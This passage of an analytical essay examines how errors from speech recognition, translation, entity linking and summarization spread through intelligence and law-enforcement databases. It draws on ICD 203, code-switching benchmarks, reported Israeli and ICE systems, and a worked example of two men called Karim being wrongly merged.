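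This classifier rates a whole recording, so it could send the sample call to a linguist but couldn't mark "fifty" as the doubtful word. The recordings were also of English read aloud, with the noise added afterwards. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how to estimate uncertainty in language models that accept audio.

### Directive 203

Analysts who do receive a probability from an earlier stage have an older vocabulary for likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), sets the terms that American analysts must use for how likely an event is. They choose between two parallel sets of words.

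| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive uses "confidence" differently, to describe the basis for an analyst's judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Confidence is usually rated high, moderate or low, and the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive remains current. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* records its reapproval in June 2023, and ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that new Defense Intelligence Agency guidance requires analysts to follow it.

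These terms cause trouble even without machines. In a paper written around 2019 and released by the government five years later, the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) complained that the original 2007 directive never defined the confidence levels. Agencies agreed on three levels but not on the criteria for them, and the 2015 revision did not end the confusion. Senior readers struggled when likelihood and confidence appeared together. NIU also argued that the two are not fully separable, and called it nonsensical to judge an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment.

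A machine's confidence score is a third kind of measure. In the sample call, 0.94 is the probability that the man said "fifteen", but he might be lying, or the road might close. If an analyst thinks that such plans go ahead seven times in ten, the probability that fifteen pumps arrive is about 0.94 × 0.7, or 0.66. (This ignores the small chance that fifteen arrive although he said "fifty".) The delivery is therefore "likely", but someone who copied the machine's figure into the report would have written "very likely". The analyst's confidence might reasonably be low, because the judgment rests on two calls and a guess about lorries. A hurried reader who sees "confidence: 94%" next to a transcript could take it for high confidence in the directive's sense.

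The recognizer's figure fits better in the description of the source, where ODNI already asks analysts to mention technical elements of collection that affect quality. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study that GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend keeping the main text of an assessment readable for non-specialists and making details of a system's performance available on request. They also warn that uncertainty can compound when one model's output becomes another's input. They list calibration among the remedies, but leave the analysts who produce the assessment responsible for weighing error rates.

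It is not known whether analysts would use such figures well. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says it is unclear how analysts respond to the uncertainty that large models express or how much it changes their trust in the models, and proposes research to find out.

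## Code words, slang and mixed languages

A speech recognizer's probabilities cover only which words the speaker said. It can get all fifteen words of the sample call right, and the report will still be wrong if "pumps" meant something else. The two Arabic messages of September 2001 posed the same problem, because a linguist could translate "the match" perfectly and the reader would still have to guess what the match was.

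Dialect and slang belong to a whole region, generation or trade, whose members use them without trying to hide anything. Code-switching means moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence, as when an Egyptian says "call me on the mobile tomorrow" in Arabic but uses the English word "mobile". A euphemism is a harmless-sounding word that a community uses for something its members would rather not name. Smugglers in one town might all call rifles "pipes", for example. An agreed code is private to the people who set it up. The two men on the sample call may have agreed last month that "pumps" would mean rifles, a meaning nobody else has ever given the word.

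A language model learns what a word means largely from the words around it in its training text. It can learn slang and mixed speech if it has enough text from people who talk that way, and it can learn a euphemism if enough people use it for long enough. It cannot learn a private code this way, because no training text contains it. Over time, a code that spreads becomes a euphemism, and a euphemism that everybody understands becomes slang.

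The invented examples below show what can go wrong at each stage.

| | Recognition | Translation | Message missed | Innocent talk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect or slang | Writes a standard word that sounds similar | Gives the standard meaning | A local word for "rifle" is not on the watch list | A joking insult looks like a threat |
| Mixed languages | Writes the English word "warehouse" as the nearest-sounding local words | Translates the nonsense | A search for "warehouse" finds nothing | A garbled word happens to match a listed name |
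| Shared euphemism | Correct | "Fifteen pipes" | The text never mentions weapons | A plumber orders pipes |
| Agreed code | Correct | "Fifteen pumps" | The text never mentions weapons | Once the code is known, anyone who buys a pump matches |

### Mixed languages

Code-switching causes most of its errors during speech recognition. Many recognizers first identify the language and then match the audio to words in that language. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, can identify the language of each stretch of speech separately, but it then transcribes the whole stretch in that language. If the sample call starts in Arabic and the speaker says "warehouse" in English in the same stretch, the service matches it to Arabic words that sound similar.

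*Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared Azure with rival services on English mixed with Egyptian Arabic, Saudi Arabic, Persian or German. The researchers, who work for the data company Perle AI, chose 300 difficult sentences for each language pair, and bilingual speakers recorded them in quiet rooms. The average word error rate was 13.2% for ElevenLabs, 38.6% for OpenAI, 39.4% for Google and 43.6% for Azure. Google trailed ElevenLabs by 2.4 points on the easiest quarter of the sentences and by 41.5 points on the hardest quarter.

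Some of these errors are only differences of spelling, such as "30" for "thirty". A recognizer may also write the English word "feature" in Persian letters. Abdoli and colleagues therefore also used BERTScore, which compares texts by how similar their words are in a language model's internal representation. For the Arabic and Persian pairs, it ranked the services in the same order as word error rate did. Abdoli and colleagues conclude that word error rate exaggerates the gaps about threefold, but that figure is unreliable because the two scales have no common unit. Spelling differences also matter more in a cascade than to a human reader, because a keyword search for "feature" in Latin letters would miss the Persian spelling unless someone had added it to the list.

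Speech recognition is much worse when speakers mix English with a language that has little training data. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested 11 systems on 2,000 short utterances that mix English and Yoruba, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers. It counted errors separately for each language and for the first word after each switch between them.

| System | Word error rate | English words wrong | Yoruba words wrong | First word after a switch wrong |
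|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 66.1% | 34.4% | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.2% | 32.9% | 97.5% | 66.8% |
| Whisper, set to English | 71.2% | 36.8% | 98.9% | 70.2% |
| Whisper, detecting the language itself | 74.8% | 46.0% | 96.6% | 73.0% |

Judging by the word error rate, about a third of the message got through, but almost all of that was English. When Whisper was left to detect the language, it recovered a few more Yoruba words but lost far more English ones. Part of the failure is unsurprising because Parakeet is an English recognizer, but an agency that does not know in advance which languages a caller will mix could easily use one too.

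About 70% of the errors in the better systems were wrong words rather than missing ones, so the transcript looks complete. If a speaker says "pumps", "warehouse" and "Thursday" in English and everything else in Yoruba, the transcript may keep the nouns but replace the Yoruba for "if" or "not" with unrelated words. Extraction would then have enough to fill in a delivery record, even if the speaker had said the delivery was conditional or not happening.

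Language models that accept audio directly introduced other errors. Qwen2-Audio copied part of its instructions into 32% of its transcripts, though a different instruction almost eliminated the problem. Some models translated the speech instead of transcribing it, which would leave a cascade with no original wording to check.

Speech recognition systems also make many errors on natural mixed-language speech. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of mixed speech in 16 African languages and varieties from YouTube videos and podcasts, and tested five systems on 12 of them. They told each system the main language of every utterance, which an interceptor often wouldn't know. The best system still had a word error rate of 35.9% on average and 45.5% on Yoruba.

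Their work also shows how a transcript can look right and still lose the meaning. Without its tone and vowel marks, the Yoruba word *oko* can mean "farm", "husband", "vehicle" or "spear". A test that ignores the marks would count *oko* as correct every time, but the translator would have to choose among these meanings. Ashungafac and colleagues therefore kept the marks when scoring.

Models that answer spoken questions also do worse when speakers mix languages. *CS3-Bench* (2025) found that six of seven such models lost 30 percentage points or more on knowledge questions when the speaker mixed Mandarin and English, although they had done well on the same kind of question in one language. *MUSCAT* (2026), a test built on scientific conversations, also found that every recognizer tested did much worse on words where the speaker switched languages, but its Turkish recordings contained only 17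 such words.

### Larger models and better recordings

Using a larger model is the usual answer to these problems, and it partly works for mixed languages. *HiKE* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested nine recognizers on 1,121 scripted sentences that mix Korean and English, counting errors by the character in Korean and by the word in English. The smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 104% and the largest 26%. But the largest still made more than six times as many errors on mixed sentences as on sentences in one language.

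Training on natural recordings of mixed speech reduced errors more than using a larger model. Paik and colleagues took a mid-sized Whisper model, which had an error rate of 37%, and trained it further on natural recordings of mixed Korean and English. Its rate fell to 10%, far below that of the model twice its size, but its errors on pure Korean rose from 3.4% to 6.0%. Separate Korean and English recordings joined end to end are much cheaper than natural mixed ones, but training on them lowered the rate only to 24%. The survey *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025) likewise lists weak results from artificial training data among the field's unsolved problems.

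*AfriSwitch* reports similar results. A model that nominally covers more than 1,600 languages had an average error rate of 51.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.6 averaged 55.1%. Sahara V2.5, a much smaller system trained for African speech, did best at 35.9%. Sahara is apparently made by Intron, the company that built the test, so an independent check would be useful. However, the previous version of Sahara came last of the five systems, at 59.9%, which suggests that the test does not automatically favor Intron's product.

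An intelligence service has an advantage here because it already holds recordings of the people it wants to understand. But it still needs linguists to transcribe enough of those recordings for training, and the FBI lacked linguists.

### Israel's Arabic models

The Israeli army has tried to exploit that advantage on a large scale. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian published in 2025, describes a large language model that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was training on intercepted Arabic. One source put the training text at 100 billion words. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had explained in a public lecture that existing models could handle the standard Arabic of books and news but not the spoken dialects.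 Spoken Arabic is rarely written on the internet, so the unit used intercepted conversations. According to The Jerusalem Post, these included Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects.

Calls with no intelligence value were also useful for training. One source described a conversation about waiting for someone outside a school as "gold". A model needs many examples of a word's ordinary use before it can recognize an unusual one. Most people on those calls were not suspected of anything, and Human Rights Watch objected to the army using their private conversations to build a tool that could later be used to cast suspicion on people.

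The model was still in training in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had started using it. Smaller models were already transcribing and translating spoken Arabic into Hebrew. One source described a model that picks out Palestinians who use words indicating "troublemaking". This kind of triage is the most vulnerable to errors caused by slang, because people who are angry or joking often use violent words without planning violence.

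The best account of specific errors comes from a 2025 Associated Press investigation that drew on interviews with current and former members of the Israeli army. An intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". In one case the software chose the wrong meaning and the person checking the translation missed the error, which could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer noticed the error only because he happened to be there.

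In another case, the system mistook a list of high school students for a list of possible militants. The spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, contained at least 1,000 names from an exam and was attached to several people's profiles as the only evidence against them. The system could have read every word in the file correctly and still misidentified the list.

According to two former senior military leaders quoted by the NZ Herald, an internal audit also found that some of the army's Arabic systems failed to understand key slang words and phrases. These accounts are valuable because they concern working intelligence systems, but they come mostly from anonymous officers and give no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the launcher mistake was. The army told the Associated Press that its tools produce targets faster without losing accuracy, and that an Arabic-speaking officer must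 review any translated call used to identify a target.

The launcher case shows that such a review can fail. +972 Magazine reported that commanders in the West Bank could read intercepts in Hebrew and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them", according to Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*.

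A large model trained on spoken Arabic should do better with the launcher word, which can mean "payment" or "grip". Everyone who speaks the dialect knows both meanings, so the training text will contain both. If the speakers also talk about rent or a bank, "payment" is far more likely, and if they talk about rockets, "grip" is. Short calls are harder, because "did you bring it, the payment?" may be all that anyone says.

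### Finding a euphemism

Software can look for shared euphemisms in much the same way. An analyst starts with sentences that contain known words for weapons, such as "he wants two thousand for the rifle and forty rounds". The software hides "rifle" and lists words that fit the gap. If people in one town keep writing "pipe" in such sentences, "pipe" will move up the list, even though a dictionary doesn't define it as a weapon.

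Identifying code words from context works best when many people use the word near other words that reveal its meaning. It works badly for new euphemisms, and a community can switch to another word if it learns that the police know the current one. Vague words such as "things" and "stuff" fit the same contexts as code words, and a watch list that included them would match nearly every call.

Telling whether a speaker is using a word as code is harder than finding the code word. An analyst may be sure that smugglers call rifles "pipes" and still not know whether a man who orders fifteen pipes is a smuggler or a plumber. A bigger model can use more of the conversation to decide, but a sentence that either man would say does not help tell them apart.

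### A code between two people

A private code takes this problem to its limit. Bayes' rule, by which the lorry's capacity raised the probability of "fifteen", shows why size does not help. The odds that "pumps" means rifles are

P(rifles | text) / P(pumps | text) = [P(text | rifles) / P(text | pumps)] × [P(rifles) / P(pumps)].

The last ratio is the odds before anyone reads the call. The middle ratio is how much likelier the men were to say these words if they meant rifles than if they did not. If they chose their code well, they would say the same words either way, so the middle ratio is 1 and reading the call does not change the odds. A model with a thousand times as many parameters could estimate the ratio more accurately, but the ratio would still be 1.

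People speaking in code sometimes make slips that a good model might detect. Suppose an analyst thinks, before reading anything, that one in a thousand calls about pumps is coded. In a later call, a man complains that the pumps jam after thirty or so. If people moving rifles are fifty times as likely to say this as people moving pumps, the probability of a code rises from 0.1% to about 5%. That justifies listening to the next call, but it is far from proof.

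Evidence from outside the conversation can do more. For example, Karim's warehouse may sell only shoes, or an informant may explain the code. A large model connected to the entity database could help by showing that there is no record of anyone in Karim's network buying a pump. But when asked what "pumps" stands for, the same model may well suggest weapons too readily, because much of the writing about coded phone calls is crime fiction and court reporting, in which the call usually did hide something.

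Once an agency knows a code word, the main problem is innocent calls that use the same word. Suppose that among a million intercepted calls, five use "pumps" to mean rifles and 2,000 are about real pumps. Before the agency knows the code, a watch list of weapon words misses all five. Adding "pumps" to the list flags all 2,005 calls, so one alert in 401 is correct. Suppose software that also checks the callers' records can dismiss 95% of the innocent calls and keep four of the five coded ones. An analyst would then receive 104 alerts, 100 of them false.

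## How a passing mistake becomes a stored fact

An analyst who receives a false alert about pumps can open the call, decide that it concerns real pumps and move on. A false entry in the entity database comes back in every query about the person it describes, perhaps years later, when the analyst reading it may never have seen the call.

A database field is also harder to doubt than a sentence. The man in the sample call said "Karim's warehouse", which could mean that Karim owns the building, rents it or works there, or that he sold it and people still use his name. Extraction software has to put something in the field, so it writes "Place 31: owner, person 207". Someone who reads only the field can't tell that the ownership was unclear. The condition about the road and the recognizer's low confidence in "fifteen" are also lost unless the database has columns for them.

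### Two men called Karim

When extraction software finds a name that fits nobody on file, it opens a new entry. It writes relations between entries as triples, such as "person 114, delivers to, place 31". It also looks for entries that describe the same person and merges them. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) also lists coreference resolution (working out that "he" and "Yusuf" are the same man) among the traditional steps, and notes that large language models can now do all the steps together.

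Suppose the callers speak Arabic. Karīm and Kārim are different names with different Arabic spellings, but both can become "Karim" in English. Person 207 is Karīm, a trader who owns the warehouse, and the database holds 12 facts about him. Person 88 is Kārim, who is on a watch list because the agency suspects him of smuggling weapons, and the database holds 40 facts about him. The linking software works from the English translation, so the name fits both men equally well.

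The linking software might well choose the smuggler, because such software often favors entries that are already prominent. *Entity Linking for Spoken Language* (Benton and Dredze, 2015) used a linker that took into account how many Wikipedia pages pointed to each candidate. In an intelligence database, the best-documented people tend to be suspects.

| Step | Correct result | Result with the wrong Karim |
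|---|---|---|
| Finding names | "Yusuf", "Karim" | The same |
| Linking | "Karim" = person 207 | "Karim" = person 88 |
| Writing relations | Place 31 belongs to person 207 | Place 31 also belongs to person 88 |
| Merging duplicates | 207 and 88 stay separate | 207 and 88 become one person |

The last row follows from the others. After the linking mistake, the database contains two men called Karim who own the same warehouse. This looks like good evidence that they are one man with two entries, but all of it comes from the mistake.

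### 12 facts joined to 40

Each of the 52 facts in the merged record is true of either the smuggler or the trader, 40 of the smuggler and 12 of the trader. An analyst who looks up either one gets all 52, so 77% of the record is false of the trader and 23% is false of the smuggler.

Combining facts from the record makes errors more likely. Of the 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible pairs of facts, 12 × 40 = 480 include one fact from each man. Someone who combines two facts at random, say a phone number and a trip abroad, therefore mixes up the two men 36% of the time. With three facts, this happens 54% of the time.

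The merge also creates false connections between other people. Suppose five of the trader's facts and 15 of the smuggler's are links to different acquaintances. Each of the trader's five acquaintances is now two links away from each of the smuggler's 15, which makes 75 false connections. A query for everyone within two links of a known smuggling contact would return the trader's customers. If the software had linked the call to the wrong man without merging the records, the smuggler's file would have contained one false delivery among 41 facts.

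The merged record can lead to further mistakes. Gao, Oard and Dredze (2017), in *Support for Interactive Identification of Mentioned Entities in Conversational Speech*, used information about people's social networks to work out who a speaker meant, because the automatic transcripts were poor. This is sensible. When Yusuf mentions a Karim, a person would work out which one he meant in the same way. But once the database lists Yusuf as a contact of the merged man, the next call that mentions both of them fits the merged record even better.

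### Finding and linking names in transcripts

Recognizers seem to make more mistakes in names than in other words, though the difference can be small. In Okocha and Grant's tests of English dictation, every system got names wrong more often than other words. The gap was largest for Deepgram, a commercial recognizer, at 9.7 percentage points. Only this gap remained clear after they allowed for the number of comparisons, and no system had a clear gap on quiet recordings. As with the sums of money in the freight calls, word error rate hardly reflects the problem, since Deepgram's gap added only 0.2 points to it.

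Benton and Dredze measured how such errors affect linking. For each of 2,140 mentions of people in American broadcast news, a linker had to match the person to an entry in a Wikipedia-based list of 818,741 or determine that the person wasn't on it, which was true in 41% of cases. The linker was right 77% of the time with correct transcripts, 55% with transcripts from a recognizer whose word error rate was 51%, and 48% with transcripts from one whose rate was 71%.

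Most of the damage came from errors in the names. The better recognizer wrote only 22% of them exactly right. It turned "Ira Magaziner" into "ira magazine" and "George W. Bush's" into "georgia the books". The linker first drew up a shortlist of entries with similar names, then used the surrounding words to choose among them. For people who had an entry, the right one reached the shortlist 87% of the time with correct transcripts but only 47% of the time with the better recognizer. When it reached the shortlist, errors in the surrounding words mattered much less. Comparing names by sound as well as spelling raised accuracy from 55% to as much as 63%.

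Those recognizers are long out of date, but a modern one had a word error rate of about 50% on the Arabic telephone calls that Sung and colleagues summarized.

Matching names by sound can put false identifications into an intelligence database. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) traces most failures in answering spoken questions to garbled names, and tries replacing each name with the most similar-sounding one in an index. That makes sense when people ask about things the index covers. But many names in intercepted calls will belong to people who aren't on file, and software that always picked the nearest match would record each of them as someone who is already in the database.

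Conversation is hard to process even when the transcript is perfect. Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Aren't We NER Yet?*, trained a language model to find names, dates and amounts, and scored it by F1, which is

2 × P × R / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of the model's finds that are right and R (recall) is the share of the real items that it finds. A perfect score is 1. They used correct transcripts, with capitals and punctuation.

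| Item | Standard test collection | Telephone conversations | Company earnings calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Numbers | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Dates | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Some of the drop may come from differences in how people labelled the three collections. Still, if dates are as hard to find as the telephone scores suggest, the software may be more likely to miss "Thursday" than "Yusuf". Recognition errors add to the difficulty. In one example, a name-finder labels the filler "uhm" as an organization. In another, "Monday, May 14th" is transcribed as "man day may for teen", and the software finds no date at all.

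The software also finds names that aren't there. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), 92% of the audio that a system marked as names really was names when the system used correct transcripts. With transcripts from two speech recognizers, the figure fell to 69% and 58%, perhaps because the name-finder had trained only on clean text. A single model that worked straight from the audio reached 81% but missed nearly half of the real names. In an entity database, a false name can become an entry for someone who doesn't exist.

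*CV-18 NER* (2026) reports that, in Arabic, the best end-to-end model had a lower error rate than the best chain of recognizer and name-finder, 38.0 against 50.2. The measure penalizes a wrong word inside a name. An agency that wants only names from a recording may therefore have a reason to use an end-to-end model for that and keep the chain for everything else.

### Names translated as months

Few public measurements show how translation changes names, and the best-known cases come from American asylum files. In 2023 TRT World carried a Thomson Reuters Foundation report in which Ariel Koren, founder of the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, said translation software had turned names into months of the year. She said her organization had "countless examples" of such errors.

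The report doesn't include the names, but Asad shows how a translation error can become a stored fact. It is a common man's name and also a month in the Afghan calendar, roughly late July to late August. If a man called Asad were bringing the pumps and the translator chose the month, extraction would record a delivery in August and no carrier, and both fields would look normal.

One case involved a chain similar to those in intelligence work. A Brazilian man who could not read dictated his asylum papers into a tablet's voice recorder, and an app translated them. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, said the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and reversed some sentences. She believes these mistakes led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention.

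These accounts show that such errors reach official files, but not how often. One translator in Koren's network estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he worked on, but people probably bring the worst files to a group that repairs translations. Google told the reporters that it rigorously tests each language in its free translation tool.

### When language models build the database

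Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, tested how extraction errors change what an analyst would conclude from the finished database. They used social registers, printed directories of prominent families and their clubs, from Denver, the southern United States and Rhodesia. Four programs read the scanned pages, and seven language models extracted who belonged to which club. The researchers compared each result with a checked version. The errors came from scanned print rather than speech, and the models date from around 2024, but the misspelled names are similar to a problem in speech recognition.

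In Denver, 67% of the false memberships examined came from a small misspelling, which created a new person or club. In Tennessee, 49% attached someone to the wrong entry because the model had picked up a different name from the same text. The weakest model, the smallest version of Llama 3, produced up to 123% more people and clubs than actually existed, while Claude Sonnet never produced more than 6% too many.

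The table shows the average error in two measures of the network at different levels of extraction accuracy. Separate groups are sets of people and clubs with no connection to the rest of the network. Density is the share of all pairs of people that have a club in common.

| F1 of the extraction | Number of separate groups | Density of the network of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or more | 47% too high | 5% too low |
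| 0.84 to 0.92 | 72% too high | 14% too low |
| 0.76 to 0.84 | 179% too high | 21% too low |
| 0.40 to 0.76 | 270% too high | 40% too low |

Cai and O'Connor suggest an F1 of about 0.92 as a rough threshold, because most of their measures were off by less than 8% at that score. The number of separate groups was a clear exception. They also found that adding random errors to a correct network, a common way to test such analyses, didn't even shift the measures in the right direction.

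These errors mostly broke the network apart, because a misspelled name moves half of a person's connections to a second entry. An agency could merge entries more freely, but that would produce more mistakes like the two Karims. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports a manual check of merges in a database built from facts that a language model already knew. Two of 100 merges between entries with the same name were wrong, as were nine of 100 merges that treated different names as aliases. At that rate, 10,000 alias merges would include about 900 false ones, although the sample is so small that the true number could be half or nearly double that. The error rate for identical names is probably higher in intercepted calls, where people often use only a first name.

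Turning stored relations back into sentences can also add meaning. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models writing prose from database triples sometimes wrote "plays for" where the data had only "club", or "official language" where it had "language". The automatic judges caught some of these changes. But in a sample that a person checked, 12 outputs contained plausible details that the data didn't support, and the judges flagged only one. A relation that an agency stores as "contact" could easily come back as "associate".

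### ICE's wiretap platform

The clearest public demand for a system of this kind comes from law enforcement. On 10 August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies about a "Telecommunications Analysis System" for its criminal investigators. According to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records*, the system would take in live wiretaps and phone, location, financial and social media records, and would hold billions of communications records. An AI assistant would transcribe, translate and summarize, and investigators could ask in ordinary language for timelines or graphs of who knows whom. ICE called the request market research and did not commit to buying anything.

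Wriston and Barragán (2026) reported in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* that, according to a 14 October notice, ICE intends to give the contract to Pen-Link, a Nebraska company, without competition. The requirements include extracting phone numbers, names and addresses from long documents, according to La Nación's *El ICE estudia un contrato tecnológico*. Wriston and Barragán also found a separate ICE project, not yet in use, to search and summarize translated wiretaps with a language model.

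ICE already uses language models for a narrower kind of extraction. The *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) from the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, describes a Palantir system called ELITE that has extracted addresses from rap sheets and warrants since June 2025. Officers review the results before acting on them. 404 Media's *ELITE* reports that the system shows a "confidence score" for a person's current address. It isn't clear whether the score accounts for the chance that the model misread the document.

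In a second request, for software to analyze detainees' phone calls, ICE asks for more safeguards. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* describes a system that would link names, aliases, phone numbers and places, and show investigators the evidence for each link. ICE would treat voice matches only as leads, and a person would have to confirm them. But *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that when a company asked, ICE said it had not set a retention period for voice profiles.

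### Why corrections don't spread

Suppose the mistake has already spread by 8 June, when a linguist listens to the sample call again, notices that the caller said Karīm, and links the delivery to the trader.

| What the mistake affected | What would put it right |
|---|---|
| The delivery record | Link it to person 207 |
| The merged record | Separate the two men's facts |
| Later calls about "Karim" | Link each one again |
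| Contact lists and link charts | Recalculate them |
| Copies in other systems | Find and replace them |
| The alert | Tell the analyst who received it |
| The finished report | Reconsider the judgment and tell its readers |

The linguist's correction fixes only the top row. In most databases, a contact list or chart is a separate result that software calculated earlier, so editing the underlying record doesn't change it. No public figures seem to exist on how often corrections reach such results in an intelligence agency. The NSA did not withdraw the Tonkin warning, which is a discouraging precedent.

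Copied errors are a particular difficulty. ICE (2016) described its case management system as including a data warehouse for sharing case information and a separate store for telecommunications data, with a connection to Pen-Link. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* describes a May 2024 list of 115 systems and services, and investigators could import results from some of them into tools for mapping and link analysis. The platform ICE asked about in August would also take in the agency's old database files. Any false merge in those files would be copied too, and the copy might look like a second source. A planted document could spread the same way.

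People can do little about such mistakes in their records. The Privacy Act gives American citizens and permanent residents a right to see and correct federal records about themselves. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, a notice about the databases that ICE searches and analyzes, came with a proposal to exempt those databases. Exemptions for law enforcement usually cover the rights to see and correct records. Even with those rights, the trader would have no reason to suspect that he shares a file with a smuggler.

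Versioning would make the merge reversible. The database would keep both records, rather than overwriting 207 with 88, and add a statement: "207 and 88 are the same person; added 1 June by the matching software; reason: same name, same warehouse." Queries would combine the two records as long as the statement stood, and withdrawing it would separate all 52 facts at once. The database would also record when it added or dropped each value, separately from the date of the event itself. An analyst could then look up what the database held on 4 June and see what information was available to someone writing a report that day.

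Dependency tracking would deal with the other rows. Each result would list the records and versions used to produce it, as a spreadsheet cell keeps its formula. When the linguist changed the delivery record, software could use those lists to find the results that depended on it, recalculate the contact lists, and mark the alert and the report as out of date. It could also find later calls linked to "Karim" because of the merged record.

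If an agency installs a better recognizer and reruns a million calls, almost every transcript will change a little, and analysts will ignore the warnings if every change triggers one. A workable system would probably warn them only when a name, number, date or condition changed. Software also cannot recalculate a person's judgment, so whoever wrote a report has to decide whether its judgment still holds without the smuggler. The system cannot track copies outside it either, so a chart that somebody has pasted into an email stays wrong.

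ICE wants a log of every use of the AI assistant in the August platform and an audit trail in the system for detainees' calls. Both would help an investigator trace a mistaken connection back to the recording. The published accounts of the two requests don't mention any way to carry a correction from the recording through to everything that came from it.

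## Faithful and unfaithful summaries of translated material

An investigator in a hurry might read only the summary of a wiretap produced by the AI assistant that ICE wants. Researchers call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it. For translated speech, that definition is incomplete because the source could be the recording, the transcript or the translation. The table shows how a summary of the sample call can be faithful to one of these but not another.

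| What went wrong | Summary | Faithful to the translation? | To the transcript? | To the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "fifteen pumps" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The recognizer wrote "fifty" | "fifty pumps" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The translator chose the wrong meaning | "fifteen engines" | Yes | No | No |
| The summarizer misread "fifteen" | "fifty pumps" | No | No | No |
| The recognizer wrote "fifty", but the summarizer changed it because Yusuf's lorry holds only twenty | "fifteen pumps" | No | No | Yes |

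A faithfulness check normally compares the summary with the text the summarizer received, here the translation. It would approve "fifteen engines" and reject the correct summary in the last row. Likewise, if a recognizer fills a silence with an invented "okay", a summary saying that the second man agreed is faithful to the transcript.

Translations contain enough mistakes for this to matter. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a briefing from a research centre that studies news and technology, cites a study of machine-translated international news in Tanzania. About 13% of the sentences contained a mistranslation, an ambiguity or some other inaccuracy. If those sentences were scattered at random, a perfectly faithful summary that drew on five sentences would have an even chance of including at least one. (Some of the flaws were small, such as "street food" becoming "food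 of the road" in Kiswahili.)

### Interpreters' mistakes in medical notes

The closest published test of what happens to translation errors in a summary comes from medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with an interpreter who made 20 deliberate mistakes. Medical students acted them out, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes.

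| Interpreter's mistakes | In scribe A's notes | In scribe B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in putting the patient's Spanish into English | 8 | 10 |
| 10 in putting the clinician's English into Spanish | 3 | 2 |
| All 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |

The first row is more relevant to intelligence work, where translation is usually from a foreign language into English. Both scribes could hear the patient's own words, and scribe A sometimes used them. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, scribe A still recorded it, but scribe B did not. A summarizer that receives only the English translation could not recover such an omission, because it has no access to the original.

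In one case, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes then listed both symptoms as denied. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an interpreter's error that reached the note, although it could also be counted as the scribe's invention. Without such borderline cases, the totals fall to 9 and 11.

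Twenty scripted mistakes are too few to give a reliable rate, and the scribes have probably changed since the test in August 2025. The study covered only the final notes, so it can't show whether a scribe failed to transcribe the Spanish or transcribed it but used the English instead.

### What summaries change

A summarizer can also distort a correct translation. Suppose the sample call continues. The first man says, "My cousin told me the police searched Karim's warehouse last week. Maybe it was the one next door." The second man answers, "Then I won't pay until I see the pumps."

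| Failure | Unfaithful summary | What the call contains |
|---|---|---|
| Added fact | Yusuf is bringing fifteen water pumps by lorry. | No mention of water or a lorry |
| Merged speakers | The man who described the delivery won't pay until he sees the pumps. | The other man said this |
| Dropped condition | The second man refuses to pay. | He will pay once he sees the pumps |
| Dropped negation | The second man will pay before he sees the pumps. | The opposite |
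| Hearsay turned into assertion | Police searched Karim's warehouse last week, or possibly the one next door. | The man heard this from his cousin |
| Doubt turned into certainty | The first man's cousin told him that police searched Karim's warehouse last week. | The man wasn't sure which warehouse it was |

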